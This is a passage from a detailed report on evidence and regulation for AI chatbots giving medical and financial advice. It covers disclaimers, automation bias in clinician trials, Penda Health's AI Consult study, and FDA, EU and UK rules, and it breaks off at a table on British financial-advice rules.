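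The choice of questions has a large effect on how often models add disclaimers, so the 14% does not mean that disclaimers have returned since 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo added them to 80.7% of its mental health answers in the earlier study but to 12% of its answers to patients in the later one. Models also differed widely in the later study, where 21 of the 41 included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers and Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%.

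Both studies sent questions to the models through an API, so they did not count the on-screen notice that products such as ChatGPT and Gemini show, which is the same for medical questions as for any others.

### Whether warnings change what people do

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared a one-line notice with more detailed warnings. They divided 500 US adults into five groups and showed them all the same five health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes". The others first read a series of cards about particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer.

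The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general cards did. But the cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on AI. Confidence was 3.97 with the short notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment could not test whether people with less trust reject mainly bad advice or good advice as well, because participants made no decisions and all saw the same answers. Every group also received a warning, so the experiment cannot show whether the usual one-line notice has any effect.

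*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small study of 52 people, included texts without a disclaimer. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. This measure is doubtful, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when the text had none, compared with 3.40 for one in bold type. Some participants took a warning about AI's limits as a sign of honesty, which made them trust the information more.

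These studies provide good evidence that detailed warnings can reduce stated trust, but none shows that a disclaimer stops anyone from following bad advice. A warning about the specific decision a person is making might work better. The man about to invest his £20,000 would probably learn more from being asked whether he will need the money within five years than from a general reminder that AI can be wrong.

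### When the alternative is no advice

Over-reliance on a chatbot has to be weighed against people's unaided judgement, which is often poor. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about where to seek care. Lay people chose correctly in 47.3% to 62.4% of cases and language models in 57.8% to 76.0%. Following a model's advice could therefore help some people, although the Oxford and German trials found no such gain.

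Counting correct decisions is also not enough to measure the benefit. In the invented example at the start of this section, 24 people corrected a mistake and ten made a new one, for a net gain of 14. If the 24 each avoided an unnecessary appointment but one of the ten stayed at home with a heart attack, the advice did more harm than good.

Savers may have more to gain, because many have no adviser. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* concludes that AI could help close gaps in access to advice but could also increase harm to consumers. Even generic advice to consider a diversified fund might help someone who has kept their retirement savings in cash for years, but the same advice could be wrong for someone saving for a flat.

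People without an adviser or doctor may also not know what to ask. Flathers and colleagues tested this with binge-eating disorder, for which US regulators have approved only one medicine, lisdexamfetamine. When asked an open question about what to do, models recommended the medicine in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. The clinicians' messages named the diagnosis and used medical terms, which may explain part of the difference. When patients asked specifically about medicines, models recommended lisdexamfetamine in 79% of answers.

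## How doctors and financial advisers rely on the tools

On written test cases, doctors usually do better with a language model than without one, but they leave out much of its good advice and accept some of its bad advice. In Kenyan clinics, a tool built on a general model improved clinicians' notes without measurably improving patients' recovery. There is very little comparable research on financial advisers.

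### Why an expert's check can fail

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. The clearest measurement in the review comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment did not use a language model, so it shows only how experts respond to advice they believe comes from AI.

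Experts also make the opposite mistake of trusting algorithms too little. Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, people distrusted and overrode an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it was more accurate. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

Checking is hardest to sustain when errors are rare. If 2% of a tool's answers are wrong, a doctor who checks every one will find nothing wrong 49 times out of 50, and she will probably check less carefully over time. A language model also writes its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones, so she can't tell them apart by their style. When the model omits something, there is no text for her to check.

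### The trial of 101 physicians

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues tested how much AI helps generalists with the NOHARM cases. Each of 101 US physicians wrote plans for six cases. They could use internet searches and reference works but no AI for two cases, those resources plus GPT-5.4 (a general model) for another two, and anything, including specialised clinical tools, for the other two. The order varied between physicians, and the researchers scored the plans the same way as the models' answers.

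Physicians scored significantly higher with access to AI. But the improvement was small compared with the gap between unaided physicians and the leading models, so physicians with AI still scored below many systems working alone.

Physicians had access to GPT-5.4 for 404 of the plans but sent it a message for only 222, although some used other AI tools instead. When they did use GPT-5.4, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Physicians who used AI scored higher than those who did not, but this comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the difficulty of their cases.

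In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often gave appropriate recommendations that the physician then left out of the plan. Physicians also thought of appropriate actions that the model had missed. To estimate how much the physicians' omissions lowered their scores, Wu and colleagues calculated the score each physician would have got by adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the plan. These combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's advice.

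In an invented case, a patient's kidney function is getting worse, and four actions are appropriate, each worth 8 points: stop her ibuprofen, repeat a blood test, measure the protein in her urine, and tell her when to come back. The physician includes the first two. The model includes the last three and adds a needless scan, a mild error worth 1 point.

| Plan | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
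| Physician | 16/16 = 1.00 | 16/32 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Model | 24/25 = 0.96 | 24/32 = 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Combined | 32/33 = 0.97 | 32/32 = 1.00 | 0.98 |

The combined plan does best because the physician and the model left out different things. It also includes the needless scan, which does little harm here, but a dangerous drug would have done far more. The calculation therefore gives a theoretical upper limit and is not a recommendation to accept everything a model suggests.

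The trial may also overstate how much the physicians overlooked. Counselling made up a larger share of the physicians' errors than of the models' errors, and doctors may not write down advice that they would give in person.

### Deliberately wrong advice

In a trial in Pakistan, researchers planted errors in a model's advice, which Wu and colleagues had not done. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a general model. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half of the doctors could consult the original recommendations, while the other half could consult a set with errors planted in three of the six. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model,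 according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given the original advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the second group's advice was flawed in only three. If those three cases account for the whole difference, the gap on them was about 28 points.

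Every doctor in the trial had access to the model, so the results cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. The error rate was also unrealistically high. Doctors who spotted one error may have become suspicious of the rest of the advice, and they might have missed a larger share of the errors if there had been fewer.

#### When a citation seems to support the error

Specialised tools with retrieval are supposed to make errors easier to catch, because the doctor can check the sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a dermatology tool that retrieves guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.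 Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

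When physicians judged that a source supported CORA's answer, they made better use of its right answers but were much less likely to resist its wrong ones. In 15 of 23 cases, physicians gave up a correct answer after judging that a source supported CORA's error. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves decided which sources were supportive, so those already inclined to accept an answer may have read its source generously. Still, citations are not a sufficient safeguard, even when doctors have to assess them.

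#### Warnings about particular answers

A more specific warning may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians had access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average of three different models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

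The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so it is unclear which helped. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because several models might make the same natural errors.

### Results from working clinics

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials in this field use written cases. But Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a tool on real patients. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and often work without a doctor to consult.

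The tool, AI Consult, is GPT-4o specialised through detailed instructions and summaries of local guidelines rather than fine-tuning. It reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows green if it detects no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

#### Fewer recorded errors

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Physicians reviewed a sample of the notes without knowing which group each visit belonged to. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. However, two physicians reading the same notes often disagreed about whether the notes contained an error.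 OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

At first, clinicians ignored many of the alerts. Between 35% and 40% of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. Their rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was initially 4.3%, which could have been due to chance, and grew to 12.7%. Penda had also made the software faster, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

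#### No clear gain for patients

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a larger test of patient outcomes at 16 Penda clinics, again assigning clinicians at random (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not.

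After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

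Experts again preferred the notes written with AI. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times higher for these notes. But the trial found no improvement in specific tasks such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure.

A study at two Nigerian clinics gives more reason to be wary of judging care from notes, because it suggests that a language model can make a plan look better on paper without making it more appropriate for the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had health workers draft a plan, which they could then revise after feedback from a model. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the assisted plans, but physicians at the clinics, who examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

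A 14-day follow-up can also miss benefits. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. If she had sent the child home, the harm might have appeared only months later.

#### Good alerts that clinicians did not follow

In the Penda trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Because so few alerts were bad, most of the unjustified decisions must have been cases of clinicians relying too little on the tool. Time pressure may be one reason, since the median visit lasted 11 minutes. Another may be that the trial, unlike the earlier Penda study, added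 no incentives to use the tool.

In another trial in routine care, researchers checked for signs that doctors were copying a model's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a statistical classifier could not tell notes by doctors whose patients had used a pre-consultation chatbot from notes by other doctors. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

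### What financial advisers can check

Experiments on how financial advisers, analysts or bank staff respond to a model's right and wrong advice are hard to find. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) notes that research has largely compared AI with professional advisers, studied services that combine them, or examined AI alone. The closest experiment studied people who sought investment advice from a model, rather than professionals who used one. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) found that users seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. They were more satisfied with a model that had an extroverted persona, even though it gave worse advice.

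Professionals should do better, but nobody knows by how much. An adviser preparing a written recommendation can often spend longer on it than a Penda clinician can spend with a patient. The adviser can look up a tax rate as easily as a doctor can look up a dose, and can ask whether the client plans to buy a flat soon. But a doctor can often order a test and get the result within hours, while an adviser may wait years to learn whether a portfolio was suitable.

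The client's tolerance for loss is especially hard to check. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports that 41% of households in a US panel gave a different answer to a question about investment risk when asked again two years later. The researchers gave seven language models 800 household profiles, changed only this answer, and measured how much the recommended share of stocks changed. They calculated that weighting the answer by its reliability would make these changes 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller.

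Simply telling the models that the answer was unreliable had a drawback, because they then moved cautious clients towards a generic middle allocation. People unwilling to take any risk were recommended 22% in stocks instead of 4%. An adviser who compares the 4% recommendation with the client's questionnaire would find no mistake, even if the client would have answered differently on another day. Asking the client the question again in a different way would be a better check.

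### When human review makes a system safer

Developers often argue that a tool is safe because a professional checks its advice, and this check can also matter legally. But a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which access to AI either helped physicians or made no significant difference, but did not reliably make them better than the AI.

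Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the tool is wrong (e), how often the reviewer puts those errors right (c), and how often the final answer is wrong although the tool was right (f):

errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The counts published by Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of those, so c was 34%. They were wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so f was 10%:

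errors after review = (61 + 67) / 736 = 17.4%

CORA alone would have been wrong in only 12.5% of cases. At the same values of c and f, review would have reduced errors only if CORA had been wrong in more than about 24% of cases. As tools improve, reviewers therefore have to get better at telling which answers to override, or they will add more errors than they remove.

This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but preventing one fatal overdose may outweigh several small mistakes that a doctor introduces. The trials also used written cases, which removed the doctor's main advantage by giving her and the model the same facts. In a clinic, she can examine the patient and override advice that was reasonable given what the model was told. Review is probably most valuable when the doctor has such extra information, but these trials could not measure that.

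Some evidence suggests that reviewers also do better when they have a separate warning about each answer, as in the trial with traffic lights, and when their employer checks whether they act on alerts, as at Penda. Training alone did not prevent errors in the Pakistani trial. Explanations may not be enough either. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

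Reviewers also need to keep the skills they use to check the tool's output. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. A hospital could ask doctors to write their own plan for some patients before they see the model's. That would keep them in practice and let the hospital measure how often they catch the tool's errors.

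## When medical advice software is regulated

In the United States, software that recommends a treatment to a patient is legally a medical device, but software that gives a doctor the same advice may be exempt. The rules usually do not cover a general chatbot, because its developer does not sell it for a medical purpose. European and British regulators also look at the intended purpose, but they have no equivalent of the American exemption for doctors' tools.

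### How intended use makes software a device

US law defines a medical device largely by its purpose. Software can be a device if its developer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, infers that intention from evidence such as advertising, instructions and the product's design. Whether software is a device does not depend on the underlying technology. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency's August statement that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". GenAI means generative AI, which produces text or images and includes language models.

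The same model can therefore be part of a medical device in one product and not in another. If a company instructs a general model to choose antibiotics and advertises it to hospitals, the product has a medical purpose. The same model sold as an all-purpose assistant has no stated medical purpose, even if thousands of people ask it about infections.

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most came through a route called 510(k), in which the developer shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.

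It is less clear whether any of them is a language model. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device. But Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that a product from UpDoc received clearance in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The FDA may not count a product as generative if its medical decisions follow fixed rules.

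### The four criteria for exemption

In December 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a clinician decide on diagnosis or treatment. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
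2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, clinical guidelines or peer-reviewed studies.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance is not binding, but developers can use it to judge which products the agency is likely to take action against.

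#### A tool for doctors

Suppose a retrieval tool reads the notes of a patient with diabetes and gives her doctor a list of treatments, with links to guidelines. It could meet all four criteria. If it also analysed readings from a continuous glucose monitor, it would fail the first, because the FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but a stream of readings as a pattern.

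The second criterion favours tools that retrieve text from sources such as journals and guidelines. The FDA (2026) asks for information that is "independently verified and validated as accurate", and these sources can meet that standard more easily than what a general model learned from the web. For the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that developers describe the software's data and validation in plain language and show doctors what is missing from a patient's record. A company that builds on somebody else's model may not know enough about the training data to describe it well.

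Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. Software that looks for signs of sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device. By the same logic, a tool sold for recognising diabetic ketoacidosis in an emergency department would need FDA review, while one that helps a doctor plan the same patient's long-term treatment might not.

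The agency's reason is automation bias, which it says can cause wrong actions and also omissions, or "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so". But the exemption still assumes that a doctor with enough time will catch mistakes, and the dermatology experiment described earlier gives reason to doubt that.

#### The same tool for patients

This tool would fail the third criterion if the company offered it to patients. The FDA states that functions giving recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". One of its examples is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from meals, blood glucose and planned exercise.

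The FDA does not enforce its rules against every such device, though. It has separate policies for low-risk software, and on 6 January 2026 it widened its policy on general wellness products. A wearable may now estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without FDA review if it is solely for wellness and does not prompt specific medical action. It may suggest seeing a professional but may not tell the user that a reading is abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, expect this restriction to confuse users, who would not know why they should see a doctor.

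#### A general chatbot

The four criteria matter only for software that would otherwise be a device. If a developer does not intend its chatbot for a medical purpose, the chatbot does not need the exemption. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots.

ChatGPT's health features show how hard it can be to establish intended use. OpenAI trains its models for health conversations but disclaims diagnosis and treatment. If the FDA decided that ChatGPT Health had a medical purpose, the product would fail the third criterion because its users are patients. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's August paper does not settle which functions are devices.

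### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its revised decision support guidance on 6 January and re-issued it on 29 January. It did not ask for public comments first, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for changes of this size.

The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA still says such a tool fails the third criterion. But if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the tool meets the other criteria, the agency now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning it does not plan to enforce the device rules. For now, this policy has much the same effect as an exemption, but the FDA can withdraw it without a change in the law.

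The FDA also deleted a statement that software giving a patient's risk of a disease fails the third criterion, and several risk scores now appear among the examples of what it will tolerate. For each one, it gives a similar product that stays regulated:

| The FDA does not plan to enforce the rules | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicting future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicting heart problems in the next 24 hours |
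| Recommending one antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Doing the same but also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Choosing a course of care for chronic low back pain | Choosing one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Suggesting a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analysing the image itself |

Parts of the table are open to dispute. Gonzalez and Newberger ask how far ahead software must predict to avoid review, since the examples show only that 24 hours is too short. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate".

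That gap is a particular problem with language models. The developer of a program that chooses antibiotics for one infection can check in advance whether each type of patient has a single suitable option. But a doctor can ask a language model anything, so one question may have a single appropriate answer and the next may have five. If the model names one treatment, its answer looks the same whether that treatment is the only suitable one or the model has missed four others. The policy is therefore most lenient toward answers that name a single treatment, even though they can easily hide an omission.

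The FDA also asks for less detail under the fourth criterion. A developer can now summarise its general approach at a level suited to the user, which helps companies protect trade secrets. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, but they also question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and suggested diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

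### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper on how the agency might regulate such devices. The paper contains 26 questions and is neither a rule nor guidance. On the paper's web page, the FDA says that it is not proposing any change in policy and has not addressed whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

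#### Two measures of risk

The FDA suggests judging each function by what it does and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The consequences range from limited to severe.

A chatbot that explains ketoacidosis to the woman in the earlier example gives her information. One that tells her she can wait until Monday directs her towards an action that could be fatal. Software that changed her insulin pump's settings without asking anyone would be acting alone. The FDA's examples show that these levels of activity alone don't determine the risk. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high although it is only information, and software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed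 strep throat ranks below software that starts stroke treatment by itself.

A developer could not lower the rating through careful wording or by adding "talk to your doctor". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should". The FDA would also consider how a realistic conversation might develop, since a chat that starts with general information can end with an instruction. It would count needless emergency department visits as harmful.

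#### Testing a model like a trainee doctor

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask. The FDA compares this problem to training doctors, who take exams and then work under supervision without first facing every possible case. It suggests a similar two-stage competency assessment for chatbots.

The first stage, benchmarking, would test up to ten abilities, depending on the product. They include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when the user rephrases a question. The company would have to test the finished product, not just the underlying model.

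The second stage, clinical confirmation, would bring the tests closer to real use. Innolitics lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

- running the product on data from past patients;
- running it alongside real care while hiding its answers from clinicians;
- having trained actors play patients;
- asking clinicians to judge its performance on real cases;
- following real patients in a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

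Actors playing patients would probably reveal problems that benchmarks miss, but only if the script has them leave out symptoms, as people in the Oxford trial did.

The FDA would accept a language model as a grader if it were independent of the developers of both the product and the underlying model. This would guard against the self-favouring described earlier. An independent grader could still be inaccurate, and Innolitics recommends checking a sample of its grades against human experts' grades.

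Lenz sees much of this as the usual medical device testing under new names. She argues that the FDA skipped the earlier question of how a developer should define acceptable performance in advance when the outputs vary and the model may keep changing.

#### Watching the underlying model

Many medical products run on a general model from another company, which can update it at any time. A hospital's chatbot could therefore start giving different advice even though the company that sold it changed nothing. The FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts that require notice. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring might have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own.

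The FDA also suggests that developers of general models could voluntarily give it confidential information about their training data, known failures and plans for updates. Device makers could refer to this information with permission, but they would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to take part.

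The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The company might repeat its benchmarks regularly, and independent clinicians might review a sample of real conversations. Innolitics welcomes the idea because tests before launch cover only one version of a model. But monitoring detects many failures only after patients have received the advice, and clinicians who review a conversation may never learn whether the patient was harmed. Lenz adds that the FDA has accepted this trade in principle but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

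### What companies, doctors and patients want

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*. The comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two measures of risk in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but does not want them to become a new system for classifying devices. If a small difference in a product's description led to much heavier requirements, companies might design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber also objects to testing general "competency" and prefers tests of the specific tasks a product is meant to do.

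The sharpest disagreement is about products for patients. The FDA suggests that these may carry more risk because patients cannot check the output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that the user's identity should not by itself determine the risk, and that a tool that prepares someone for an appointment is less risky than one that tells them to change a medicine today. That is true, but a chatbot that someone consults at home at night would still rank as risky by the Chamber's own test, which asks whether a qualified person reviews the advice before anyone acts on it.

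Doctors and hospitals mainly want developers to take responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups consider developers best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Who pays damages is a separate legal question. Some patient advocates and ethicists go further and want more oversight of general chatbots. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that this oversight should apply whether or not companies market the chatbots for health.

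The comment period closed on 19 October, and the FDA does not appear to have published draft guidance or any other formal response since. Either could take years. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later.

### State laws on AI doctors and therapists

The FDA regulates products, while the states license doctors and therapists. This division becomes less clear as products do more of a clinician's job. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Several states have passed their own laws.

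California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bans titles, phrases and design features that falsely suggest an AI system's advice comes from a licensed professional. It applies to companies that develop such systems and to those that offer them to the public. The law does not regulate the accuracy of the advice, so a company can offer a chatbot that gives dangerous advice without violating it, provided the chatbot is not presented as a licensed professional.

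Therapy has attracted stricter laws. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices but none for mental health conditions, according to Mondaq. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and although they may use AI for administrative and supporting work, they may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts public self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so its effect on general chatbots is uncertain.

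Nevada bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental healthcare. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and it restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. A company that operates nationally therefore has to satisfy several state laws, which UpDoc's chief executive called a patchwork. Some of these laws may face challenges in court, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to contest state AI laws.

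### European device rules and the AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers many tools that the United States exempts. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under an earlier directive, that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. The FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings to doctors about drug interactions.

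Under the EU regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. Software whose errors could cause death or irreversible harm belongs in class III, the highest. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before it goes on sale. A tool that only searches medical literature may not be a medical device, but one that recommends treatment for a particular patient probably is, whether the user is the patient or a doctor.

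The AI Act adds further duties. Medical devices that use AI and need a notified body's assessment count as high-risk, so their developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules:

| Applies from | Rules | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general models, such as technical documentation | Unchanged |
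| 2 August 2026 | Duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses listed in the Act, including triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

Medical AI is still regulated during the delay, because the device rules already apply. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the group of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. It argues that companies should not have to satisfy two overlapping sets of requirements.

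A general chatbot without a medical purpose is not a medical device in the EU either. Its developer must follow the rules for general models and make clear to users that they are talking to AI, but neither duty requires evidence that the chatbot's medical advice is safe.

### The British position

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, although Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. In 2023 the MHRA said that a language model is likely to be a medical device if a company develops, adapts or promotes it for a medical purpose. A general model with no claimed medical purpose is unlikely to be one.

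Being classed as a medical device brings less scrutiny in Great Britain than in the EU, because much medical software in Britain is still in class I, the lowest. Manufacturers of class I software declare that it meets the requirements, with no outside assessment. A doctor's tool might therefore count as a device in Britain but not in the United States, yet face little more scrutiny in Britain before it goes on sale. The MHRA plans to move some software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

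The table applies the current rules to the three products. The entries describe the usual position, which a product's claims or functions could change.

| Product | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that gives doctors treatment options and sources | Exempt if it meets all four criteria | Probably a device that needs outside assessment; AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2028 | Probably a device, often without outside assessment in Great Britain |
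| The same tool for patients | A device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules if the risk is low | Probably a device, as for doctors | Probably a device, as for doctors |
| General chatbot with no medical claims | Outside FDA oversight at present; some state laws may apply | Not a device; AI Act's rules for general models and disclosure apply | Unlikely to be a device |

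## When financial advice from a model is regulated

In Britain, a company that sells a chatbot as an investment adviser probably needs a regulator's permission and must check that the advice fits the customer. A company whose general chatbot gives the same advice currently has neither obligation. American law is less clear about general chatbots because its definition of an investment adviser is broad.

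### One question, three answers

Suppose the man with £20,000 in savings asks a model whether to move it into a share fund. The table shows three possible answers and how British rules would normally treat them.

| Kind of answer | What the model tells him | Usual position in the UK |
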